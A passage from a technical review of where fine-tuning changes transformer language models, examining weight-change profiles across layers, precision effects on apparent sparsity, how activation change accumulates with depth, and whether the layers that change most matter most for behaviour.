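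Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found the opposite of the usual pattern of later layers changing more. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 passages from 43 books. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely reproduced books from its training data when given a passage to continue. Afterwards, it could reproduce text from several popular books that were not among the 43. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the median overlap between its continuations and the real text was 0.91 out of 1.

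Ma and colleagues divided each weight's change by the weight itself to find where the model had changed. About 14% of weights changed by more than 1%, and 0.15% by more than 100%. These larger changes were concentrated in the earliest of the 80 blocks, where the share of weights affected was about seven times higher in the attention matrices than in the feed-forward matrices. They concluded that sparse, highly localised updates were enough to restore the model's recall.

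The two percentages are weak evidence that the update was sparse, because any weight close to zero has a large relative change even if it barely moves. Suppose the weights and their changes follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, and the changes have a standard deviation $s$ times that of the weights. The share of weights that change by more than a fraction $t$ is then

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s}{t}\right).$$

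With $s = 0.0023$, the formula gives 14% of weights changing by more than 1% and 0.15% changing by more than 100%, which matches the reported figures. An ordinary update spread across all the weights, with a relative change of only 0.23%, could therefore produce both figures.

The peak in the early blocks is more informative. For large thresholds, the formula is nearly proportional to $s$, so the peak suggests that relative change was greater in those blocks. This could be because their updates were larger or because their original weights were smaller. The peak does not show that the early changes restored the model's recall. Showing that would require an intervention such as a layer swap.

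| Study | Model and training | Measure | Where the change was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internò and colleagues | Orbit model, full fine-tuning | Relative | Blocks 5–10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning | Absolute, attention only | Top layers |
| Wang | Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Relative | Almost flat |
| Wang | Llama-3.2-1B, base to instruct | Relative | First and last blocks |
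| Wang | Gemma-2-2B, base to instruct | Relative | Middle blocks |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen, Tibetan text and tasks | Absolute | Embeddings, output matrix, then layers 21–26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, LoRA | Share above a relative threshold | Earliest blocks |

In these studies, weight change does not always increase towards the output. The studies differ in model, data and measure, so they do not show which of the three causes a particular pattern across layers.

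### Reinforcement learning and sparse changes

Reinforcement learning usually changes weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. A weight counted as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. The reinforcement-learning group included DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

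In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, a similar share of weights changed in every layer except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed, so the changes were not concentrated near the output. They also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight in the new models ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training, and the new models scored slightly higher on average than the fully trained ones.

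Later work suggests that the apparent sparsity depends largely on numerical precision. Because bf16 rounds large weights more coarsely, a fixed threshold treats large and small weights differently. For example, a weight of 0.001 can move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged, because that step is only about 0.000008, which is below the threshold. *The Path Not Taken* therefore used a threshold proportional to the weight's size for the counts in the previous section. Most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

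*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) shows that the share of weights left unchanged by an update depends on numerical precision, even within a single run. After an update during reinforcement learning, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights were unchanged. Converting the weights to 16-bit formats made this share much higher, and converting them to an 8-bit format made it higher still.

Supervised fine-tuning can look sparse for the same reason. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) calculated what share of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B are too large for a typical Adam step to move when training uses bf16 without a 32-bit master copy. The share was 99% at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and 36–46% at 0.00005, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Reinforcement learning tends to use low learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made their runs unstable.

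Rounding may also explain why normalisation layers seem not to change. Their weights are often close to 1, where neighbouring bf16 values are at least 0.004 apart. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 would normally move a weight by no more than about 0.001, which is too little to change the rounded value.

*The Path Not Taken* compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the query matrix of block 13, the sets of weights that changed in any two runs had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Training may favour certain weights, as the paper argues, but rounding alone would also produce some overlap, because all five runs started with the same large weights and rounding hides changes to large weights most.

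Measuring the size of the changes avoids having to choose a threshold, and it also shows that reinforcement learning changes weights less than supervised fine-tuning does. In the released models that Shiromani examined, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model moved them by 0.06–0.15%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found smaller changes after reinforcement learning in two Qwen2.5 models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced a relative change of about 0.11% in both the attention and feed-forward matrices of a 14-billion-parameter model. No weight in that model moved by more than 1% of its matrix's standard deviation, so a threshold set at that level would count none of them as changed.

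Such small changes can still matter. Shiromani compared real updates with random changes of the same size and measured how far each shifted the model's predictions, using KL divergence. The shift from supervised fine-tuning was about five times that from random changes, and the shift from reinforcement learning was roughly 400–1,500 times as large. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's outputs have changed, even when it is measured over the whole model.

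A change can be spread across many weights and still lie mostly in one direction. In a 40-layer chess model, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed one feed-forward matrix in layer 19 the most, and that 89% of that change's squared norm lay in a single direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes in their models had nearly full rank, but the two results are compatible because rank counts every independent direction of change, however small.

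The evidence does not show whether reinforcement learning spreads change more evenly across layers than supervised fine-tuning does. Layers with the same share of changed weights can still differ in how much those weights changed, and the published models also differ in learning rate, data and length of training. A fair test would train the same model both ways and compare the changes in 32-bit precision.

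### A checklist for comparing profiles

A difference between two profiles is easier to interpret if the comparison meets these conditions:

- The profiles cover the same modules and, as with gradients, show each type of matrix separately.
- They use the same normalisation. For example, *Sparse but Critical* divides the total change by the sum of the old and new weights' sizes, so a uniform 1% increase gives a value of about 0.005 instead of 0.01. Reporting $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F$ and $\lVert W_0\rVert_F$ for every matrix lets readers calculate either absolute or relative change.
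- The embeddings, output matrix and normalisation weights appear separately from the blocks. Some models use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output, and it should count only once.
- The weights have the same precision, preferably 32-bit. If only rounded weights are available, the report should give the number format and any threshold.
- The runs use the same learning rate for every layer, or the report gives each layer's rate.
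- The measurements come from comparable points in training. *PRISM* (2026) found that most of the weight change in its reinforcement-learning runs occurred in the first 200–400 of 960 steps, while the set of changed weights kept growing.
- Models with different numbers of layers share a scale of relative depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, as in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025).
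- Several runs use different random seeds, and the plot shows each run as well as the average. Shiromani repeated one DPO run with two data orders, and the total weight change came within 1% of the released model's. That is reassuring about the total, but two runs can have the same total and still distribute it differently across the layers.

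## Why activations change most near the output

Fine-tuning produces its largest changes near the output much more consistently in activations than in weights. A later layer's activations include the changes from every earlier layer, so they can differ more even if all the layers' weights changed equally. Larger weight changes in later layers, the explanation given in the third step of the popular argument, are therefore not necessary to produce this pattern.

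The size of a weight change can also be a poor guide to its effect on activations. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a method called T-All in a 28-block model. T-All changed the weights more (0.602% versus 0.506%), but it changed the activations at the last prompt token less, by an average of 27.8% of their original size versus 87.1%. This pattern held in every block measured.

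### How change accumulates through depth

Let $h_l$ be the residual stream after block $l$ in the base model and $\hat h_l$ the stream at the same point in the fine-tuned model. Because every block adds to the stream in a pre-norm model, the difference between the two is a sum:

$$\hat h_l - h_l = \delta_0 + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_l .$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the difference in the token's starting vector, and $\delta_k$ is the difference between what block $k$ adds in the two models. Suppose that $\delta_0$ is zero and each of twelve blocks contributes a difference of size 1. The total after block 12 is 12 if these differences all point the same way, and $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, if they are independent. In both cases the change is largest after the last block, even though every block contributed the same amount.

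The stream itself also grows, so a larger absolute change is not always a larger relative one. Suppose each block adds an independent vector of size 10, so that the stream's size is 10 after block 1 and about 35 after block 12. If fine-tuning changes each block's output by a vector of size 1 and these changes are independent, the accumulated change is 10% of the stream at both points. If the changes all point in the same direction, it rises from 10% to about 35%.

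This example leaves out the way later blocks respond to the changes they inherit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, included this response in an analysis of transformers with random starting weights. They added a random change to the weights of every layer and estimated how far the normalised output would move. Let $D_i$ be the variance of the change after sublayer $i$, and let $\beta_i^2$ be the share of the stream's variance that this sublayer has just added. Their result corresponds to

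$$D_i = (1-\beta_i^2)\,D_{i-1} + \beta_i^2\,(D_{i-1} + C) = D_{i-1} + \beta_i^2\, C .$$

The first term is the inherited change, carried by the residual connection. The second is the sublayer's own output, which passes on the inherited change and adds a new change of variance $C$. All of the earlier change therefore remains, and each sublayer adds to it.

In a pre-norm model whose sublayers all add equal amounts, $\beta_i^2$ is $1/i$, so $D$ grows roughly as the logarithm of depth. In a post-norm model, $\beta_i^2$ is constant, so $D$ grows in proportion to depth. In a 12-block model (24 sublayers), the typical change after the last block is about 1.6 times that after the first block with pre-norm and 3.5 times with post-norm. Liu and colleagues changed the weights randomly and found that the results fitted these growth rates closely ($R^2 = 0.99$). The fit was looser ($R^2 = 0.75$) with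 real Adam updates, which are neither random nor independent of the weights.

Quantisation alters a model's weights slightly by storing them with fewer bits, and experiments with it show that changes carry forward through the layers of trained models too. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) quantised one layer of OPT-2.7B at a time and left the others at full precision. Relatively large errors from early layers stayed at about the same relative size through all the later layers. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) quantised all the layers of several Qwen3 models and split the error after each block into a part inherited from earlier blocks and a new part. The inherited part was larger than the new part in the early, middle and late stages of the network.

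Unlike rounding errors, the changes made by fine-tuning are selected to reduce the loss, so the two may accumulate at different rates. But the same pattern appears in fine-tuning. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) found that predictions read from later layers changed most even when most of the trained weights were in lower layers.

### Procrustes distance and CKA

To compare a layer in two models, a researcher runs both on the same inputs and collects the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Subtracting the average row from each matrix and dividing by its Frobenius norm removes differences in average position and overall scale. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

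$$d(X,Y) = \min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}\, .$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance is 0 if the two sets of activations have the same shape, and is at most $\sqrt 2$ (about 1.41).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs are close to one another in each model. Its linear form, for matrices with the average row subtracted, is

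$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

It is 1 if the similarities between inputs are unchanged, so researchers often report $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ as the amount of change.

Both measures subtract the average activation across inputs, so neither detects a vector that fine-tuning adds equally to every input's activations. Such a vector could still alter behaviour, for example by making refusals more likely on every prompt. The relative difference, $\lVert \hat h_l - h_l\rVert / \lVert h_l\rVert$, can detect it because it is sensitive to both shifts and rotations.

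CKA is also insensitive to changes outside the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and 99 others have a variance of 1. If fine-tuning keeps the large coordinate and replaces the other 99 with unrelated values, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is only about 0.000001, while the Procrustes distance is 0.14, which is small but visible. Transformers often have a few coordinates much larger than the rest, so this can affect real measurements.

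### How change varied with depth in 240 runs

Billa measured both quantities in the largest study of this question, with 240 training runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but the study also included the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. In the main experiments, Billa trained nine of the models on 475,000 Wikipedia sentences. Billa then compared each model with its base version at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the layers to 100%, using 290 short mathematical and relational texts.

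In one broad group of training objectives, models predicted missing or following text. In the other, called "contrastive", they learned to produce useful vectors for whole sentences. One contrastive objective, SimCSE, makes two encodings of the same sentence more alike than encodings of different sentences. Barlow Twins makes the two encodings agree while reducing the overlap in what their coordinates represent.

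Billa trained every combination of model and objective in five standard ways: with a learning rate that decreased towards the input, with one rate for all layers, with LoRA, with the normalisation weights frozen, and with the lower half of the layers frozen. This gave 190 runs, and in 189 of them a straight line fitted to the seven Procrustes distances rose towards the output. The exception was CodeGen, a model trained to write code, with Barlow Twins and frozen normalisation weights.

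The total of 189 makes the pattern look stronger than the separate profiles do. In 38 of the runs, the lower half of the layers was frozen, which makes a rise very likely. The fitted line can also rise when the last layer did not change most. In six of the ten contrastive runs on Pythia-160m, the change peaked in the middle of the network, and the line rose only because the first measurement was so low.

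| Procrustes distance at depth | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked words, one learning rate | 0.088 | 0.121 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.223 | 0.261 | 0.344 |
| BERT, masked words, lower half frozen | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.219 | 0.323 |
| GPT-2 medium, next token, one learning rate | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.813 |
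| Pythia-160m, SimCSE, one learning rate | 0.245 | 0.903 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.632 |

When BERT was fine-tuned with its lower six layers frozen, the activations in those layers still changed, and the change grew from 0.058 to 0.090 between 10% and 40% of the way through the network. This change must have come from the embeddings, the only trainable weights below those layers, so it shows directly that layers inherit changes from earlier in the network. At the three depths measured in this range, the change was about two thirds as large as when every layer was trainable.

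In Billa's CKA measurements, the last of the seven depths accounted for an average of 41% of the total change in BERT, 47% in Pythia-160m, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT-125m. Billa attributes the variation to architecture, but the choice of measure also has a large effect. When OPT continued to learn next-token prediction, the last depth accounted for all of the change measured by CKA but only 56% of the change measured by Procrustes distance.

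The sudden jump in GPT-2 may also have a technical cause. Billa loaded the models with the Hugging Face software library, which normally returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation and the earlier layers' activations without it. If the study used these outputs, the values at 100% depth include the final normalisation, but those at 90% do not. This normalisation has a learned scale that can shrink unusually large coordinates, making changes in the others more visible. The normalisation could also explain why Pythia's distance suddenly falls at the last depth. Measuring the last block's activations before and after the final normalisation would show whether it causes these sudden changes.

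Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The largest changes, as measured by CKA, occurred in about the last tenth of the layers.

The results also depend on the inputs used for the comparison. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The two had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers differed on prompts containing instructions. Both tests used the same two models, so a profile measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Billa repeated the measurements for BERT with 290 Wikipedia sentences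 and again found a rise for every objective.

Steepness also depended on the objective. Before training, Billa estimated how different each new objective was from the original one by comparing the gradients they produced. In eight of nine models, objectives that differed more from the original tended to give steeper profiles, although there were only four or five objectives per model. As in the earlier comparison of BERT tasks, a layer's distance from the loss cannot by itself explain these differences.

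### Results of the equal-step control

The equal-step control tests whether later activations change more because later layers take larger steps. After each AdamW step, Billa rescaled the change in every layer:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l^{\text{old}} + \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_l^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert + \epsilon}\,\Delta W_l .$$

$\Delta W_l$ is the change AdamW has just made, $\tau$ is the trust ratio of 0.001, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every layer therefore moves by 0.1% of its weight norm at each step, in the direction of AdamW's update. The embeddings, final normalisation and output weights form another group, which also moves by 0.1%.

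Billa applied the control to five transformers, each with four objectives. BERT, GPT-2 and OPT have sequential blocks, in which the feed-forward sublayer receives a stream that already includes the attention sublayer's output. Pythia and CodeGen have parallel blocks, in which both sublayers receive the same stream and add their outputs to it together.

The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to Procrustes distance against depth, where depth runs from 0 to 1. A slope of 0.3 means the distance rises by about 0.3 from the start of the network to the end.

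| Model and objective | Blocks | Decreasing rate | One rate | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked words | Sequential | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERT, SimCSE | Sequential | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2, next token | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, Barlow Twins | Sequential | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| OPT-125m, next token | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| OPT-125m, SimCSE | Sequential | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.23 |
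| CodeGen, next token | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| CodeGen, SimCSE | Parallel | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Pythia-160m, next token | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160m, SimCSE | Parallel | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.11 |

With equal steps, the slope stayed positive in 10 of the 12 combinations with sequential blocks. The two exceptions were OPT and GPT-2 with SimCSE, and GPT-2's slope was almost zero. With parallel blocks, only CodeGen's two text-prediction objectives kept a clearly positive slope. Billa concludes that sequential models have a depth structure of their own, while much of the rise in small parallel models comes from differences in gradient size.

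When Pythia learned to predict hidden stretches of text, its equal-step slope was borderline, at +0.018. Billa counts this slope as lost in the total for parallel blocks (2 of 8 kept) but as kept in the total for text-prediction objectives in the four models other than BERT (7 of 8 kept). Counting it as lost in both seems more reasonable, since it is about a tenth of the slope in the ordinary runs. That would lower the second total to 6 of 8.

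The slope can also be near zero when layers changed by different amounts. In Pythia's next-token run with equal steps, the activation distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40% depth, then fell to 0.48 at the output. The rise and fall cancelled in the fitted line.

The difference between block designs did not persist in larger models. Billa repeated the next-token runs with one larger model of each type:

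| Model | Blocks | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The equal-step slope was 0.296 higher with sequential blocks in the small models but 0.166 lower in the larger ones. The order reversed, although Billa describes this as a narrowing of the gap. Each equal-step slope comes from a single run, and OPT and Pythia also differ in their pretraining data and other design choices, so the results give little reason to think that block design determines whether the slope persists.

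### Why a surviving slope is hard to interpret

Changes to activations accumulate across layers even when every layer's update is the same size. Even if each block changed its own output by the same amount, later activations would contain more of these changes. A larger activation change in later layers under equal-sized updates therefore does not show that those layers have a special role in learning the task.

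Accumulation alone could explain BERT's masked-word result. With equal steps, its distance rose from 0.29 to 0.51, a factor of about 1.8. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, equal random changes would produce a larger factor, about 3.5, across a 12-block post-norm model. The comparison is rough, because BERT is not a random network and its weight changes were neither small nor random.

OPT-125m is harder to explain this way. Random changes would give a factor of about 1.6 in a 12-block pre-norm model like this one, but its next-token distance rose from 0.09 to 0.38, a factor of about 4. Changes that point in similar directions accumulate faster and could account for most of this, and the final normalisation may account for some of the rest. Later blocks may also have responded more strongly to the same relative weight change. The total distance does not show how much each of these contributed.

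The equal-step runs also used one learning rate for every layer, instead of the decreasing one used in the standard runs, so the fairest comparison is with runs that also used one rate. Using them as the baseline makes little difference for most objectives, but it reduces the starting slope for CodeGen with SimCSE from 0.40 to 0.15. BERT trained for three passes through the data in the standard runs and only one in the equal-step runs, so changes in its slope could partly reflect the length of training.

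Like the LARS and LAMB rule, the control can amplify noise. Billa notes that contrastive objectives gave the early layers of these decoder models (all the models in the control except BERT) gradients close to zero. In OPT with SimCSE, the distance at 10% depth was 0.009 in both the decreasing-rate and one-rate runs, but 1.19 with equal steps. This disturbance then carried through to every later layer. The negative slope may therefore reflect noise added near the input rather than the profile that would appear if gradients were equal.

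The Procrustes distance has a maximum of 1.41, which flattens such profiles of change across layers. In Pythia's equal-step SimCSE run, all seven distances were between 1.08 and 1.20, so later layers had little room to differ more from the base model than early layers did.

Billa chose the trust ratio to match the total representation change of standard training approximately, but many equal-step runs changed far more. In Pythia's next-token run, the distance at 40% depth was nearly nine times as large as with one ordinary learning rate. Even in random directions, 15,625 steps of 0.1% would move a layer by about 12.5% of its weight norm. Repeating the control with several smaller trust ratios would show whether the slopes disappear only when the changes are this large.

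### Measuring each block's own change

Giving the fine-tuned block the base model's activations removes the inherited change. Let $f_l$ be block $l$ in the base model and $g_l$ the same block after fine-tuning. The difference after the block then divides exactly into two parts:

$$\hat h_l - h_l = \underbrace{g_l(h_{l-1}) - f_l(h_{l-1})}_{\text{local change}} + \underbrace{g_l(\hat h_{l-1}) - g_l(h_{l-1})}_{\text{inherited change}} .$$

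The local change is the difference between the two blocks' outputs on the same input. The inherited change is the difference between the fine-tuned block's outputs on the two models' inputs. *FeatCal* (2026) uses this decomposition to study models made by merging the weights of several fine-tuned ones, and it works equally well for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Suppose fine-tuning changed only block 5 of a 12-block model. An ordinary comparison of activations would show differences from block 5 to block 12. The local change would be zero at every block except block 5.

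To measure it, a researcher would:

1. Run the base model on a fixed set of texts and save the input to every block.
2. Pass each saved input through the corresponding fine-tuned block, without running the fine-tuned blocks before it.
3. Subtract the base block's output from the fine-tuned block's output on the same input.
4. Average the size of this difference over the texts and token positions.

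Dividing the result by the size of the base block's contribution, $f_l(h_{l-1}) - h_{l-1}$, shows how much the block's computation changed. Dividing it by the size of the whole stream shows how large the change is compared with everything later blocks receive. If a block adds a vector of size 10 to a stream of size 100 and fine-tuning changes that vector by 2, the ratios are 20% and 2%. In pre-norm models, where the stream grows with depth, the two ratios can vary differently across layers, so it is best to report both.

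A small local change can still have a large effect later. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves that each later block multiplies an error by at most $1 + K$, where $K$ is the block's maximum sensitivity to its input. If $K$ were 0.05 in each of 11 later blocks, an error could grow by up to 71%. Researchers sometimes estimate the actual growth with derivatives, but *ViT-AdaLA* (2026), a paper on adapting vision models, warns that this approximation can be inaccurate when the activations have changed a lot. The two-part decomposition is exact for changes of any size.

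The main weakness of using the base model's activations is that a fine-tuned block may have learned to respond to something that only earlier fine-tuned blocks produce. If block 8 has learned to mark certain requests and block 24 has learned to trigger a refusal when the mark is present, block 24 will show little local change on base activations because they don't contain the mark.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, found that the effect of later layers can depend heavily on the activations they receive from earlier layers. Zhou studied five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. At the first position where the two models in a pair preferred different next tokens, Zhou measured the difference in score between those tokens. Replacing the base model's later layers, from about 60% depth onwards, with the instruction-tuned ones shifted this difference towards the instruction-tuned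 model's choice. The shift was 0.76 when the instruction-tuned layers received base activations and 2.44 when they received activations from the instruction-tuned model's earlier layers. A test with only base activations would have captured less than a third of the later layers' effect.

By contrast, the later layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, could have their effect without the changes that fine-tuning had made in earlier layers. On mathematical prompts, they shifted the score difference by 3.43 with activations from the base model and by 3.28 with OpenMath2's own.

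A researcher can also give both blocks the fine-tuned model's activations and calculate $g_l(\hat h_{l-1}) - f_l(\hat h_{l-1})$. If this difference is much larger than the local change on base activations, the fine-tuned block's new computation depends on what earlier blocks learned.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach to study what such changes do. At every layer, the researchers keep the base model's feed-forward sublayer and train a small network beside it, which takes the same input and adds the difference that fine-tuning made. Because they train these networks to reproduce the whole model's activations and predictions, a network at one layer could partly compensate for errors at another. This makes the method less suitable for measuring each layer's own change.

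Combining the local measurement with the equal-step control would test the third link more directly than either alone. If the local change were the same size in every block while the total rose towards the output, accumulation would explain the rise. If the local change also rose, later blocks would be responding more strongly to equally large relative weight changes. Repeating the run with the training data in a different order would help identify noise, because changes the task requires should be similar in both runs, while amplified noise should point in unrelated directions.

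## Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

The last step in the popular argument is that a behaviour is located in the layers that change most. Layer swaps test this directly. Comparing how much each layer changed with an estimate of how much it matters takes less compute but gives weaker evidence. In two such comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, the layers that changed most were not the ones most closely linked to performance.

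### The best case for gradient size

Gradient size does have a direct connection to learning. If training changes the weights of each layer $l$ by a small amount $\Delta W_l$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_l \langle G_l, \Delta W_l\rangle ,$$

where $G_l$ is the layer's gradient and the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. Each term is one layer's share of the change, to first order. Under plain gradient descent, $\Delta W_l = -\eta G_l$, so a layer's share is $-\eta\lVert G_l\rVert^2$. If two layers have gradient norms of 3 and 1, their shares are in the ratio 9 to 1. The first layer accounts for 90% of the drop in loss and the second for 10%.

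Adam weakens this relationship but does not remove it. Suppose the two layers have the same number of weights, their gradients are constant and differ only in scale, and Adam moves every weight by $\eta$. Both layers then change by the same amount, but each layer's share of the loss reduction is proportional to the sum of its absolute gradients. The first layer's gradients are three times as large, so it accounts for 75% of the reduction and the second layer for 25%.

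Gradient size can therefore indicate how much a layer contributes to reducing the loss, even when it does not predict how far the weights move. But this does not mean that later layers contribute more. In the earlier estimate for a 24-block pre-norm model, the first block's gradient was about 3.5 times as large as the last block's. Under plain gradient descent, the first block would contribute about 12 times as much to reducing the loss.

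The relevant gradient is the average over the training data, because noise from individual batches cancels to first order. In the earlier example of a noisy layer, the average gradient had norm 1, although a single batch's gradient had a norm of about 10. A layer with a steady gradient of norm 3 would have nine times the noisy layer's expected share.

The strongest recent evidence for gradient scores comes from Sehanobish and Lovering, who trained only a small selection of the entries in LoRA's second matrix, $\theta_B$, and froze everything else. Before training, they scored each entry by the size of its average gradient. They then compared training the highest-scoring entries with training the same number chosen at random. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The instruction scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and the mathematics scores are for GSM8K, a set of school problems.

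| Training | Base model | Random entries | Highest-scoring entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on instructions | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, on mathematics | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |

In reinforcement learning, training 10,000 well-chosen entries out of millions worked as well as full LoRA, while training randomly chosen ones achieved almost nothing. Which entries were trained hardly mattered in supervised fine-tuning, where gradients were much more consistent from step to step and almost any selection could accumulate useful updates.

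Between 70% and 98% of the highest-scoring entries were in layers 0–4, near the input, whereas the popular argument implies they should be in later layers. This result does not prove that the early layers were necessary, because the random entries were spread across the whole model. Selecting random entries only from layers 0–4 would show whether the layer or the individual entry mattered.

Sehanobish and Lovering also tested whether gradient scores could identify the important entries in a fully trained LoRA update. They set entries to zero, starting with those with the largest average squared gradients measured before training. In all four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell faster than when they removed entries at random. The drop reached 12.2 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model where LoRA's whole benefit was 21.6 points. This is evidence that the scores help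 predict which changes matter, although the test compared individual entries, not layers.

### Loss Change Allocation

A first-order estimate for one step says little about a whole training run, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced Loss Change Allocation to add up the contributions over time. For weight $i$ at step $t$, its simplest form is

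$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta_t}\left(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}\right).$$

The gradient is computed on the whole training set, even though the optimiser uses only a small batch at each step. A negative value means that the weight's movement lowered the loss. Adding the values for a layer's weights over all steps gives the layer's total contribution to the change in loss.

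Real steps are often too large for this approximation. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2$ and a step moves $\theta$ from 1 to 0.2. The gradient at $\theta = 1$ is 2, so the approximation gives a drop of $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. The actual drop is 0.96, because the slope decreases as $\theta$ falls. In the networks Lan and colleagues studied, adding up first-order estimates overstated the total drop in loss by between 75% and more than 4,000%.

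They corrected this by also measuring the gradient at the middle and end of each step and combining the three gradients with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. In the example, the gradients are 2, 1.2 and 0.4, their weighted average is 1.2, and the predicted drop is exactly 0.96. The correction reduced the error over a whole run to less than 0.3%.

The experiments used small image-recognition networks trained from random weights. Only slightly more than half of the weights lowered the loss at a typical step. In ResNet-20, a residual network trained by gradient descent with momentum, the first and last layers raised the loss on balance over the whole of training, and did so consistently across ten runs. The last layer had this effect even though it was closest to the loss and its updates came from its own gradients.

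No layer could raise the loss under plain gradient descent with tiny steps, because its contribution to the change in loss would always be $-\eta\lVert G_l\rVert^2$, which is never positive. Momentum and larger steps make it possible. Lan and colleagues suggested that the last layer raised the loss because momentum, which makes each update depend partly on old gradients, made it respond too late to changes in the other layers. When they reduced momentum in that layer alone, it began to lower the loss, but neighbouring layers lowered it less and some eventually raised it.

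Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved both training and test loss. Freezing the first layer did not help, because the other layers then did less to lower the loss. A layer's total therefore measures its contribution in one run, and does not predict what would happen if that layer were frozen. Not every network has layers that raise the loss, since every layer lowered it in two simpler networks trained on handwritten digits.

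### Why a share of the loss is not a location

Even an exact allocation describes the loss on all the training tokens, most of which may have little to do with the behaviour being studied. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured how much fine-tuning changes token choices by having a fine-tuned model write an answer and checking how highly the base model ranked each token. *The Imitation Game* (2026) did the same with a model fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The base model's first choice matched the fine-tuned model's token at 78.9% of positions, and that token was outside the base model's top three at only 5.5%. The paper attributes much of the shift to content and presentation, not only to reasoning.

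Similarly, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated a simple part of what a model learns from alignment training and added it to the base model. The tokens that changed were mostly ones that organise a response, such as an opening "To find".

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 95 are routine and five determine whether it is correct. If training lowers the loss by 0.1 on each routine token and by 1 on each of the other five, the routine tokens account for 9.5 of the total drop of 14.5, or about 66%. A layer that learned only the format could then account for the largest share of the loss reduction without affecting correctness.

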